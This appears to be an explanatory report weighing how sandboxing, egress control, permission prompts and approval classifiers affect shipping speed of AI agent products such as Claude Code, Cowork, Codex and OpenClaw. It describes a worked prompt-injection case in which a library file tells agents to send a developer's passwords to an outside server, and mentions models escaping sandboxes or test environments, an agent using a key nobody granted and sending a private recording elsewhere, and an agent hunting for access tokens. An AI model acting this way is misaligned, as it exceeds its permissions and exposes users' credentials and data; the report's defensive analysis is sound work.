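# Containment and the speed of feature development in AI agent products

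## What containment is and how it could affect shipping speed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands and fetching web pages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents as products, many of which write software. Each company has to decide how much of a customer's computer, data and network its agent can reach. Containment means limits on what an agent can reach or change, enforced outside the model. Builders disagree about how containment affects the pace of product development. Some think strict limits slow a company down because every new feature has to work within them. Others think a company can add limits in steps with little effort, and that it ships more over time because it loses fewer weeks to accidents and attacks.

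### Why agents need access

An agent with no access to anything would be safe but nearly useless. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine and can use the files there, the network, and the shell (the text interface for giving commands to an operating system). According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a coding agent has limited usefulness without that access. To fix a bug, an agent has to read the code, change it, and run the tests, which often depend on libraries from the internet.

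The same access makes failures more damaging. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of a failure from the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do if it failed or was attacked. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but every permission an agent receives increases the blast radius. A failure can start with a careless or malicious user, the model itself, or an outsider. Claude models, for example, have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task. An outsider can use prompt injection, diverting the agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in content it will read.

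### One task under three safeguards

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks an agent to fix a checkout page that charges the wrong tax. The agent has to read the code that calculates tax, download a newer version of a tax library, edit two files and run the tests. Suppose also that an attacker has added a command to the library's instructions file for any AI agent that reads it to send the developer's saved passwords to an outside server.

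With permission prompts, the user must approve each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code began this way. Anthropic describes a default in which the agent can read but must ask before it changes a file or runs most commands. The developer approves the download, both edits, the test run and a second test run. During that sequence, the agent also asks to run a long command containing an unfamiliar web address, and the passwords are safe only if the developer reads it properly. Users pay less attention as prompts accumulate, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's users were approving about 93% of prompts.

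With containment, the agent does the same job inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits a program's access to files, the network and other programs. The sandbox that Anthropic later shipped for Claude Code lets the agent read files, lets it write only inside the project folder, and blocks the network by default. The developer adds the library's download site to an allowlist of permitted destinations, and all other destinations stay blocked. This restriction on where data can go from inside the sandbox is called egress control. The agent can then download, edit and test without interruption. If it obeys the attacker's line, the command runs but fails even if nobody notices it, because the outside server is not on the allowlist.

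Containment also needs ongoing maintenance. If the new library also fetches a table of tax rates from a second site, that request fails too, and a person has to work out why and extend the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The protection is also incomplete. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any route to the network can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with write access to the project can still damage it.

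With automated approval, a second model approves actions instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as mass deletion of files, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The tax fix goes through without a click. The classifier may well stop the password command, but it will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic calls it "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". If the classifier passes the command and no sandbox surrounds the agent, the passwords leak. A product can use all three safeguards at once.

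Containment also varies in strength, even among Anthropic's own products. The chat product claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's machine and starts quickly. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, first shipped inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine isolates more strongly than a process sandbox but takes more time and computing resources to start and run. Anthropic chose it because a typical office worker cannot judge whether a shell command is dangerous. Strict containment denies by default and grants no exceptions from inside the boundary. The first version of Cowork is an example, since no component had the authority to make an exception. Claude Code is an example of incremental containment, in which a company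 introduces or tightens limits while the product keeps shipping. It launched with only permission prompts and gained its sandbox later.

### Shipping speed and user output

In this debate, "speed" can mean shipping speed or user output. Shipping speed, or product velocity, is how fast a company releases working features in its agent product. User output is how fast the people using that product complete their own work. Containment can affect the two in opposite ways. For example, a team that spends three extra weeks putting a web-browsing feature behind a boundary ships more slowly, but its customers get more done if they can then leave the feature running overnight.

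Most of the published figures measure user output. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are bundles of proposed code changes. Those pull requests are the customers' work, and neither number measures how fast Anthropic added features to Claude Code or how fast it would have done so under tighter or looser limits.

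The 25% is also hard to attribute to auto mode, because people who turn on such a feature may already have been the busiest users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI coding tools at one software company were nearly two standard deviations ahead of other developers before they adopted the tools.

A gain in user output can also increase shipping speed in one case, when an agent company's engineers are themselves users because they build the product with the company's own agent. How much shipping speed increases depends on what happens between writing code and releasing it.

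### Why the measures of delivery disagree

Developers save their work in commits, each a small reversible change to the code. A pull request asks colleagues to review a set of commits and merge them into the main version. A release packages the merged code under a version number. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, measures the time from a commit until the change is running in production, meaning live for users. Harvey's *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* calls this interval change lead time, and defines deployment frequency as the number of deployments in a given period. DORA also measures problems, such as the share of deployments that need immediate repair. Comparisons across older reports need care because DORA redefined recovery time in 2023 and added a fifth measure in 2024 (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*).

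These measures cover different stages of development, and work can pile up between stages. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set out, in June 2025, to double merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the load on each reviewer also doubled, and pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from first commit to merge or closure than comparable ones. A manager would therefore have seen the team's speed double when counting pull requests, but changes taking longer to get through when measuring lead time.

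Averages can also mislead. CircleCI (2026), a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams, reported that the average number of daily runs rose 59% in a year, while the median team's rose 4%. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, wrote that median activity rose 15% on feature branches, the copies where developers try out changes, and fell 7% on the main branch, from which teams normally ship. CircleCI sells testing infrastructure, so it has an interest in the conclusion that testing is the bottleneck, but the branch figures are based on simple counts.

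Counting pull requests also has a weakness, because they have no fixed size. Shore points out in *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* that one can hold ten lines or ten thousand, and that people will produce more of them if they know their managers are counting. That is a fair worry about any target, but it does not seem to explain the doubling that He and colleagues observed, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and splitting up the work would have shrunk it. They caution that throughput is only a proxy for productivity, and none of their checks measured how much the added code accomplished.

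Counting deployments or releases has a similar problem, since one release may contain thirty features and the next only bug fixes. Showing that containment slowed a company down therefore requires a count of working features or a similar measure, which companies seldom publish.

### From writing code to shipping it

The best measurement of the gap between coding and release comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, and followed more than 100,000 developers. They sorted the tools into autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own and return a finished pull request.

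A fair comparison is hard to find in such a study because, by 2025, many developers who looked like non-users were probably using AI privately. Comparing adopters with them would understate the effect. Demirer and colleagues instead paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They measured each developer's weekly output relative to that developer's own average over the eleven weeks before adoption. Their preferred estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

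Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the 30% covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, and the matching figure for commits is 140%. That gap is very large, though smaller than the one between 180% and 30%, the figures used together in the paper's abstract and in Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

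The estimate for releases is the least certain of the set. Most developers publish no release in a typical week, and the researchers had to exclude everyone who had published none before adopting a tool. Claude Code users show a gain of 29%, while the estimates for the other two interactive tools, from GitHub and OpenAI, are close to zero with wide margins of error. The data also cover only public repositories, and companies develop much of their commercial software in private ones. The overall pattern, in which gains shrink from code to releases, looks more reliable than any single estimate. When the researchers ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with no AI features, commits jumped briefly but showed no lasting effect, so it is hard to attribute the AI results to people adopting tools during busy periods.

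Demirer and colleagues explain the drop-off by weak links: output at each stage needs both the work arriving from the stage before and human effort at the stage itself. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stays fixed. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more incoming work can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they expect the gap to narrow as AI tools take over later stages.

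Containment work involves deciding what a new feature is allowed to access, writing the rule and checking that it holds. This is mostly judgement and review. If judgement and review already limit the pace of releases, an extra day spent on them delays a feature more than an extra day of coding would.

### A simple model

The trade-off fits into one line of arithmetic. The model below is an illustration: it comes from no study, and its numbers are invented.

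Features per quarter = (T − F − pL) / (w + u)

A team has T engineer-weeks in a quarter. Building containment is a one-off task that takes F engineer-weeks. The chance of a serious incident during the quarter is p, and such an incident would take up L engineer-weeks. Each feature takes w engineer-weeks of ordinary work, and containment adds u to that.

Suppose a team of about nine engineers has T = 120, w = 4 and L = 40. Without containment, F and u are zero. If p is 0.2, the team expects to lose 8 engineer-weeks to incidents and ships (120 − 8)/4 = 28 features. Now suppose the team has already built containment, so F is again zero, and p has fallen to 0.05. It expects to lose only 2 engineer-weeks, which leaves 118 for features, and the number it ships depends on u.

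| Extra work per feature (u) | Features per quarter |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5 |
| 0.1 weeks (half a day) | 28.8 |
| 0.21 weeks (about one day) | 28.0 |
| 0.5 weeks (two and a half days) | 26.2 |
| 1 week | 23.6 |

The contained team matches the uncontained one only if u stays below about 0.21 weeks, or roughly one working day per feature. That limit is tight, and it falls further if incidents are less disruptive, to about two hours per feature when L = 10. It also falls if AI makes features quicker to write while the containment work stays manual. Halving w to 2 lowers the limit to half a day.

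Building the boundary also takes engineering time. If F is 12 engineer-weeks and u is half a day, the team ships about 26 features in the quarter when it builds containment and nearly 29 in each quarter after that, so it makes up the lost output in the third quarter after the build.

The uncontained team's expected figure of 28 is an average over quarters that differ widely. In four quarters out of five it has no incident and ships 30 features, and in the fifth it ships 20. A contained team with u at 0.2 ships between 28 and 29 in a quarter without an incident. The uncontained team therefore looks faster most of the time, even though the two averages are almost the same. Engineers who judge containment by their last few quarters could sincerely report that it slows them down.

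The model leaves out customers won through better security, customers lost after a breach, and harm to users, which isn't measured in engineer-weeks. It treats p as fixed, although each new feature may give attackers another way in. It also omits the features that a boundary rules out or makes possible. For instance, Anthropic publishes a container setup for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. Finally, the model assumes that F is incurred all at once, whereas a company that adds containment in steps would spread F over time and see p fall gradually.

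Using a single value of u for every feature is probably the most doubtful simplification. A feature that changes how the agent words its replies may need no containment work, while one that connects the agent to a new outside service may need weeks of it. An average of 0.2 could mean one day on every feature, or four weeks on one feature in twenty, which would noticeably delay that feature's launch.

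## The case that strict containment slows agent products

The features most likely to need weeks of containment work are often the ones that make people want an agent, such as access to a browser, a company database or the user's own files. When a boundary blocks everything by default, engineers have to open a path for each of these features before they can find out whether anyone likes it. A competitor with no boundary can release the same feature that day. People who build agents have described several parts of this extra work, though mostly as design problems and seldom as the reason for a late launch.

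### Each new capability needs an opening

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative to sandboxing, it called sandboxing high-maintenance and said that anything needing the network or the host (the user's actual computer) "breaks isolation". The maintenance it had in mind falls largely on the people who use Claude Code and configure its sandbox, so the complaint is mainly about how much users get done. But the company building the product faces the same problem earlier, when it decides how a feature will reach the network or the host from inside the sandbox.

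Folder access in Cowork shows how containment can add work to a simple feature. For users, the feature lets Claude work on the files in a folder. To contain it, Anthropic ended up offering three kinds of access (read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting) and letting companies restrict which folders employees can connect. Its engineers also had to handle symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If the software checks whether a path is allowed before it follows the link, a link inside a permitted folder can lead the agent outside that folder.

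Some features do not work inside the containment boundary. Cowork's computer-use feature lets Claude operate applications on the user's own desktop by taking screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, Anthropic tells users that this feature runs outside the virtual machine. A company that allowed no exceptions to containment would have had to leave the feature out or give the agent a separate desktop to control.

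OpenClaw, a product that had no containment boundary, illustrates how much time it takes to make an opening in one. It is a free, open-source agent that carries out tasks on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview published by the Lex Fridman Podcast, its creator, Peter Steinberger, described an early prototype that he had built to support only text and images. He absent-mindedly sent it a voice message. The agent identified the audio format, converted the file, found an OpenAI key, sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription and answered his question.

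Steinberger got a voice feature without writing any code for it. In a strict sandbox, the agent could not have reached the key it used, and OpenAI's transcription service would probably not have been on the allowlist. The message would have failed, and he would have had to build the feature himself. However, the agent also used a credential that nobody had given it for this purpose and sent a private recording to another company. Anthropic says auto mode should block a similar case, in which an agent searched a machine for access tokens after a login error. Deciding which keys an agent may use, and for what, is a large part of containment work. Skipping that decision saves time as long as the agent's guesses happen to be acceptable.

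### A tight boundary limits what the product can do

Adding engineers will not speed up a feature that a containment boundary rules out. The usual example is the temporary container where claude.ai runs code. Anthropic says the container's blast radius is minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do". Someone who wants 300 receipts renamed and sorted has to upload them and download the results, and the next session starts with an empty workspace.

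Felix Rieseberg, an engineer on Cowork, argued in an interview with the podcast Latent Space, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, that an agent needs the same tools as its user and will otherwise be "hamstrung". He compared an agent without those tools to a software developer whose employer provides no computer and instead sends code back and forth by email.

The ceiling could be raised, though. By October 2026, Cowork sessions ran by default in temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers, similar to the claude.ai container. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, these sessions save files to the user's account and can reach folders on the user's computer through the desktop app, which checks each request against the user's permissions. So the low ceiling seems to have come mostly from how little Anthropic had connected to the container. Raising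 it took a good deal of building, and some of the ceiling remains, because the session cannot reach the computer when the desktop app is offline. Anthropic still called the desktop version the full experience in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*.

Isolation also made it possible to offer Cowork's intended users some features that would have been hard to offer without it. Rieseberg told Latent Space that giving Claude its own virtual machine would be a good idea even for someone who did not care about safety. Inside it, Claude can install programming languages and write scripts without asking a lawyer or a marketing manager to approve each installation. This works even on an office laptop whose user is not allowed to install anything.

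### How Cowork's boundary changed

Cowork is the best-documented case of a company starting with strict containment and then loosening it. The original design ran everything inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that passes results to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. The folder the user chose was visible from inside the virtual machine, but passwords and keys were kept out of it.

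Running the agent inside a virtual machine made the product less reliable. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable, and the agent could not help diagnose the fault because it ran inside that machine. One person in a Hacker News discussion tried to run Cowork on a Mac that was itself a virtual machine. The setup did not allow one virtual machine inside another, the error messages were cryptic, and that person never got to use the product.

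Anthropic responded by moving the agent loop to the host and leaving code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Cowork can still respond to the user and work with files and web pages, but commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are small programs that connect an agent to other tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they depended on. Some also had to run on the host because they needed to connect to programs there, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets company administrators decide which ones to allow.

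After both changes, security teams still could not monitor activity inside Cowork with the endpoint detection and response software that many companies put on employees' computers to watch for attacks. When they asked Anthropic why, the reason was that the isolation containing Claude also blocked this software. Anthropic offered event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but acknowledged that these are not the same as live monitoring. Its architecture overview still warns companies about the gap, which now extends to cloud sessions because those run outside the company's computers. A commenter on Hacker News said that security teams typically block virtual machines for this reason. A product can ship on time and still wait months for a customer's approval, although Anthropic gives no figures for sales it lost or delayed this way.

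### Delayed releases and changed designs

Anthropic describes these as problems with a design it had already built, and does not name any release they delayed. The changes took engineers away from building features, but the company has not said for how long.

Anthropic says that traditional security work, such as configuring networks and checking the identity of internal services, dominated its preparations for claude.ai's code execution. This comes closer to evidence of delay, because the work took time before launch. But much of it would have been necessary for any service that runs many customers' code on shared servers, with or without an agent.

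Containment may also have slowed Cowork's Windows release. Cowork's virtual machine relies on Apple's software on a Mac and on Microsoft's on Windows, so Anthropic had to make the boundary work on both. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, the Windows version became available on February 10, 2026, after the Mac version. A Windows app needs a lot of other work too, and Anthropic does not attribute the delay to the virtual machine. Rieseberg did tell Latent Space that his team had started writing a new networking component to help Cowork work inside companies that inspect their internet traffic. He thought a much simpler version of Cowork had probably been possible, but said it would have broken on most users' computers.

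Anthropic still assembled Cowork in about ten days from parts it already had, so the first version's strict containment evidently did not delay its launch. Keeping the containment strict became difficult once people with unusual computers, local databases and corporate monitoring began to use the product.

The loosening's effect on security is harder to judge. Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach. That is a good argument for the code, but Anthropic also says that in a local session, reading and writing files in connected folders, fetching web pages and running local MCP servers now happen on the host. The virtual machine used to control these actions, and permission checks in Anthropic's own application now do. Anthropic has warned that its home-made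 components have failed where standard ones held. "Minimal" is the company's own assessment, and it published no test comparing the two designs.

The change to the agent loop still looks like a sensible trade. It fixed a fault that made the product useless for some people, and it kept the strongest isolation around the riskiest activity, running code that a model has just written. Moving the MCP servers gave up more protection, since they now run with whatever access the host allows them. Some customers would have preferred to keep the stricter containment despite the inconvenience. In the discussion where Felix Rieseberg called the virtual machine "a real trade-off" and asked for feedback, someone from a small regulated firm urged Anthropic not to relax its standards, because an agent outside the sandbox would be a more attractive route for stealing data.

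The history supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic would have had little reason to abandon full strictness if it had caused few problems. But Anthropic kept a good part of the protection after dropping the part that caused the most trouble, and a company could choose that looser arrangement from the start.

### What users report

In the same discussion, several users, including one who had opened Cowork only by accident, complained that its virtual machine took up about 10 gigabytes of disk space. Another found that it clashed with their company's traffic-routing security software unless they started the two programs in a particular order. Rieseberg told Latent Space that macOS overstates the space used, but he acknowledged that the slower start was a real drawback.

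A systematic study gives a better idea of how common such problems are than complaints in a forum. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) read 3,864 bug reports, and the discussion beneath each, from the public issue trackers of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and classified the bugs by root cause. Permissions and security accounted for 160 bugs, or 4.1%, including 85 from insufficient permissions and 48 from security restrictions that blocked an action. Errors in connecting to outside services caused 21.4% of all the bugs, and faulty configuration or setup caused 15.9%.

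The 4.1% probably understates the role of containment. The researchers had no category for sandboxes, so they might have classified a blocked download as a network problem and a blocked file as a path problem. Adding every bug they attributed to networks, file paths and operating-system restrictions brings the total to about 14%, which is surely too high. They also discarded reports they attributed to user misuse or misconfiguration, which could easily include forgotten allowlist entries. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these data that containment causes most bugs in coding agents. The study did not measure how long the bugs took to fix, which is what matters for shipping speed.

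In a smaller survey, Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) questioned 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 ran their agents in a sandbox and 7 had given up doing so. Of those 33 people, 8 had struggled with networking, 8 with recreating their tools and settings inside the sandbox, and 7 with sharing files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts, a startup community and university forums, and he treats the results as anecdotal.

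Prasakis then built a Mac sandbox called SideKernel and compared it with four others on 23 practical tasks, such as pasting an image to the agent or opening a network port while the sandbox was running. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had a built-in way to do 19 of the tasks, compared with 12 for the other three. He was judging his own product, but the spread is still informative because all five use lightweight virtual machines. Tools with the same kind of isolation can differ a lot in how much trouble they cause, and some of the trouble users attribute to containment comes from unfinished tooling.

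Containment tooling takes time to finish, and a builder short of time has to leave something out. Prasakis postponed custom allowlists and logs of the agent's outside connections, both among his original goals. He also relaxed the usual deny-by-default rule in places to make SideKernel easier to use.

### Competitors that skip containment

Customers can see a new feature the day it comes out, but may never notice containment unless it fails or gets in their way. If being first brings users, and users bring contributors and attention, a careful company could lose a market to a careless one before any accident happens. OpenClaw is the obvious example.

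Steinberger told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had wanted a personal AI assistant since April 2025 but had assumed the large AI companies would build one. In November, annoyed that nobody had, he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code in an hour. He later put his own agent on a public Discord chat server with "no security", because he had not built the sandboxing yet. Its only protection was an instruction to listen only to him. Strangers tried to hack it while he kept working in public, and he says that is when people understood what the project could do. Interest grew quickly from January 1, 2026. Steinberger made about 6,600 commits that month, and by the time of the interview more than 175,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it. According to *Agents Unleashed*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, the project drew 2 million visitors within a few days.

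The public demonstration would have come later if Steinberger had insisted on building the sandbox first, so that part of the argument is correct. How much later is unknown, and at the rate he was working the delay might have been short. He also describes sandboxing as something he hadn't got to yet, so OpenClaw is an early and rather reckless example of adding containment in steps.

It is less clear that skipping containment explains why OpenClaw beat the alternatives. Steinberger says it won because his competitors took themselves too seriously, while he wanted the project to be fun and weird. OpenClaw was also free, worked through apps people already had on their phones, and had no corporate customers to lose. Rieseberg says Anthropic had been building prototypes of something like Cowork for about a year and a half without releasing them. Caution about security could be one reason, but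 he does not say so, and he says the company makes many prototypes the public never sees.

Builders at large companies describe strong pressure to ship. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that AI labs are under "enormous time pressure to release new models" and that people there had been working sixty-hour weeks. He also described a trade-off between how much access a model has during training and how safe the training is. Saxe was talking about training and testing models, and product teams may face different pressures. He did not think the pressure justified the recent cases in which models escaped their test environments, which he believed better sandboxing and human monitoring would have prevented.

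The same limit applies to an OpenAI developer's remark, after one of those escapes, that the problem is not as simple as "just put it in a sandbox". In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Kingscote (2026) quotes the developer with some sympathy and calls the whole field of agent sandboxing "exhaustive and exhausting". But Kingscote says that while the environments in which labs test models' hacking skills need a whole system of defences, an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own computer. Most agent products probably fall between these two cases.

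OpenClaw's early users accepted risks that an ordinary customer might not. Goldman (2026) wrote in February that the project had shown how reckless AI agents can get while attracting a devoted following. Some fans added the missing containment themselves. Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run their agents on. That month Steinberger joined OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he next wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he said would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

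## The case that containment added in steps need not slow them, and the practices it relies on

A company that sells agents to ordinary customers will probably need containment at some point, so it often has to choose how much to build before launch and how much to leave for later. The case for incremental containment is that such a company can start with a basic boundary, tighten it while the product ships, and still release about as many working features over a year or two as it would have with no boundary. Agents have been built roughly this way by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. The claim is an inference from what the three companies built and the reasons they gave, since none of them states it outright.

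Adkins, Valchev and colleagues at Google come closest to arguing that containment added in steps need not slow development. In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, they call the belief that security improvements have to create friction "a myth". They present this as an opinion and admit that some of their methods may not work in every organisation. They were also writing about software in general, in 2020, before companies sold agents like the ones in this report. OpenAI (2026) sets a similar aim for its own employees' use of Codex, which should be "productive inside a bounded environment". This aim concerns users' output, and it bears on shipping speed only because many of those employees build OpenAI's products.

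### A firm boundary lets a company grant more access

If a boundary limits the damage an agent can do, a company can let the agent do more within that boundary. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says the access has made its developers more productive. Anthropic attributes the change to better models as well as containment. It also says that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can change live data.

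A boundary can also make features possible. An agent that needs approval before each command can't usefully run overnight, when nobody is there to give it. Stripe's *Minions* describes coding agents that the payments company built for its own engineers. They run on the same type of machine that the engineers write code on, which is ready in 10 seconds. The machines are cut off from the internet and from live systems, so Stripe does not ask anyone to approve the agents' actions. By the time of the second part, the company was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code, though people reviewed them all. It is unknown how many it would have merged with a looser boundary. Stripe seems to have needed little new containment, since it already had isolated machines for its staff.

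The figures that agent companies publish on this point also describe users' work. For example, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports 40% fewer stops for Cursor. A better example for shipping speed is Google App Engine, which runs code written by outside customers. Adkins and colleagues say that Google's security team could have judged it too risky to launch. Instead, the product and security teams built several layers of protection together, which made the launch possible. However, Google built this strong boundary before the launch, and Adkins and colleagues do not say how long that took.

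### One boundary can serve many features

Containment work grows with the product when every new feature needs its own opening. It grows more slowly if engineers build an opening once and reuse it for later features. O'Reilly's *Design Tradeoffs*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes an internal framework for building web applications. The framework's team worked with Google's security and reliability teams throughout, and the framework now prevents most common kinds of web vulnerability in projects that follow its rules. It also automated chores such as setting up tests and deployments, which gave developers another reason to adopt it. The chapter notes that large organisations gain the most from such investments because they can spread the cost over many projects. A startup with one product would gain less.

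Claude Code's cloud sessions work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a saved environment sets what a session can reach on the network and what software it starts with. The same environments apply whether a user starts the session from a browser, a terminal, a phone, the desktop app or Slack, or schedules it in advance. Anthropic could presumably add some of these entry points without designing a new boundary for each.

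The more features use a shared component, the sooner it saves more time than it took to build. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that connecting the agent to an outside service takes a week of containment work, and that a shared component would cut this to one day but take 8 engineer-weeks to build. Each connection then saves 0.8 weeks, so the team recovers the building time by the tenth connection. If it ships 28 features a quarter and one in five is a connection, that happens before the end of the second quarter. Handling connections one by one would be faster for a team that only ever makes three.

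### Initial and sustained speed

The O'Reilly chapter distinguishes initial velocity, the pace of a project early in its life, from sustained velocity, the pace it can keep up afterwards. Small teams in particular tend to put off security until they have customers. According to the chapter, this may speed up the first release but usually slows the project significantly later. Security depends on the whole design, so adding it late can require many changes at once, which can introduce new security faults. Emergencies also disrupt the schedule. The chapter compares putting off security to skipping tests. A team that skips tests and copies files onto its servers by hand will probably get a demo out quickly, but could well be behind schedule by the third release.

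The chapter's evidence is mostly the statement that "experience shows" this, plus a reference to two programmers who have made similar observations. Google has plenty of experience, and the argument is plausible. But Google was also able to wait for the benefits, whereas a startup that loses its market in the first year won't benefit from being able to sustain its speed later.

The argument is also stronger for starting early than for adding containment late. A company that launches an agent with no boundary and builds one a year later is doing the kind of retrofit the chapter warns about. Elsewhere in the book, Google concedes that teams will add much of their security work to existing products, and that many such retrofits can succeed. An agent sandbox may be one of the easier ones, because the operating system can restrict a command without changes to the program it runs.

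Splitting containment work into steps does not by itself let a team ship more features. Suppose the model team from earlier has half a day of extra work per feature. If it spends 12 engineer-weeks on containment in one quarter, it ships about 83 features over three quarters. If it instead spends 4 engineer-weeks in each quarter, and the chance of a serious incident falls from 15% to 10% to 5%, it ships about 82. With no containment, it would expect to ship 84. These totals are too close to show which approach is faster, so any real advantage of working in steps has to come from something the model omits. The company might launch earlier, or it might learn from users which limits are worth building. Anthropic put Cowork's agent loop inside the virtual machine and then had to take it out, work that a more modest first version would have avoided.

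### Using isolation tools that already exist

The first practice that limits how much containment slows development is using standard tools. Those that held up in Anthropic's products include gVisor, which sits between a container's programs and the core of the operating system, and seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks risky requests to that core. Skilled attackers had been testing both for years before anyone sold an AI agent. A company that uses them has less code to write, and its security reviewers can concentrate on the new parts.

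Cursor's engineers considered four ways to contain an agent on a Mac. Haugland reports that Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. The engineers chose the fourth, Seatbelt, an Apple tool from 2007 that restricts a command and everything the command starts. Apple deprecated it in 2016, so relying on it carries some risk, but Chrome still uses it. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on a Windows computer. The code editor Zed also uses Seatbelt on Macs and WSL on Windows. Using these existing tools saved both companies a good deal of building, though Zed offers no sandbox to Windows users who work outside WSL.

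OpenAI wanted Codex to work directly in Windows but found no suitable existing tool for containing it. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that in September 2025 Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. One Windows tool suited only apps whose needs are known in advance. Another ran programs in a separate, disposable desktop and was unavailable in the Home edition of Windows. A third would have opened the user's project folder to other untrusted programs.

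OpenAI assembled its own sandbox from smaller Windows features. The first prototype gave the agent's commands a special identity that could write only in approved folders, which worked well. To block the network, it changed settings so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address, but a hostile program could ignore those settings. The redesign kept the file controls but ran the commands under a separate Windows user account, which a firewall rule could cut off from the network. The drawback was a setup step that needs an administrator's permission. OpenAI could only partly follow the advice to keep custom parts few, though even its custom design left enforcement to Windows.

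Enforcement by the operating system also spares engineers from endlessly maintaining rules about which commands an agent may run. Before it had a sandbox, Cursor relied on a list of commands that an agent could run without asking. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, even harmless-looking entries gave agents more power than users wanted, and the company chose to build a sandbox instead of writing ever finer rules. Finer rules would have failed anyway because, as Zed explains, an agent barred from running Git, the standard program for recording code changes, can run it from inside another program. A sandbox restricts what a process can access however it was started, so engineers do not have to anticipate every way an agent might run a forbidden command.

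### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox. This holds whether the cause is a careless user, a model taking a shortcut or an attacker, so engineers don't have to defend against each separately. Cowork's virtual machine receives a temporary token with limited permissions for each session instead of the user's passwords. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's login.

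Separating the agent loop from the sandbox can provide the same protection and make the product faster. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service for companies that build their own agents, in which the loop runs outside the sandbox where code executes. This design keeps credentials away from the code and lets Claude begin reasoning before any container has started.

By default, commands in Claude Code's local sandbox can read most of the user's computer, including folders where developers commonly keep keys to cloud services. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* tells users to block access to those folders. The default keeps more tools working, but it leaves the network rules as the main protection for the keys.

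### Opening access on request

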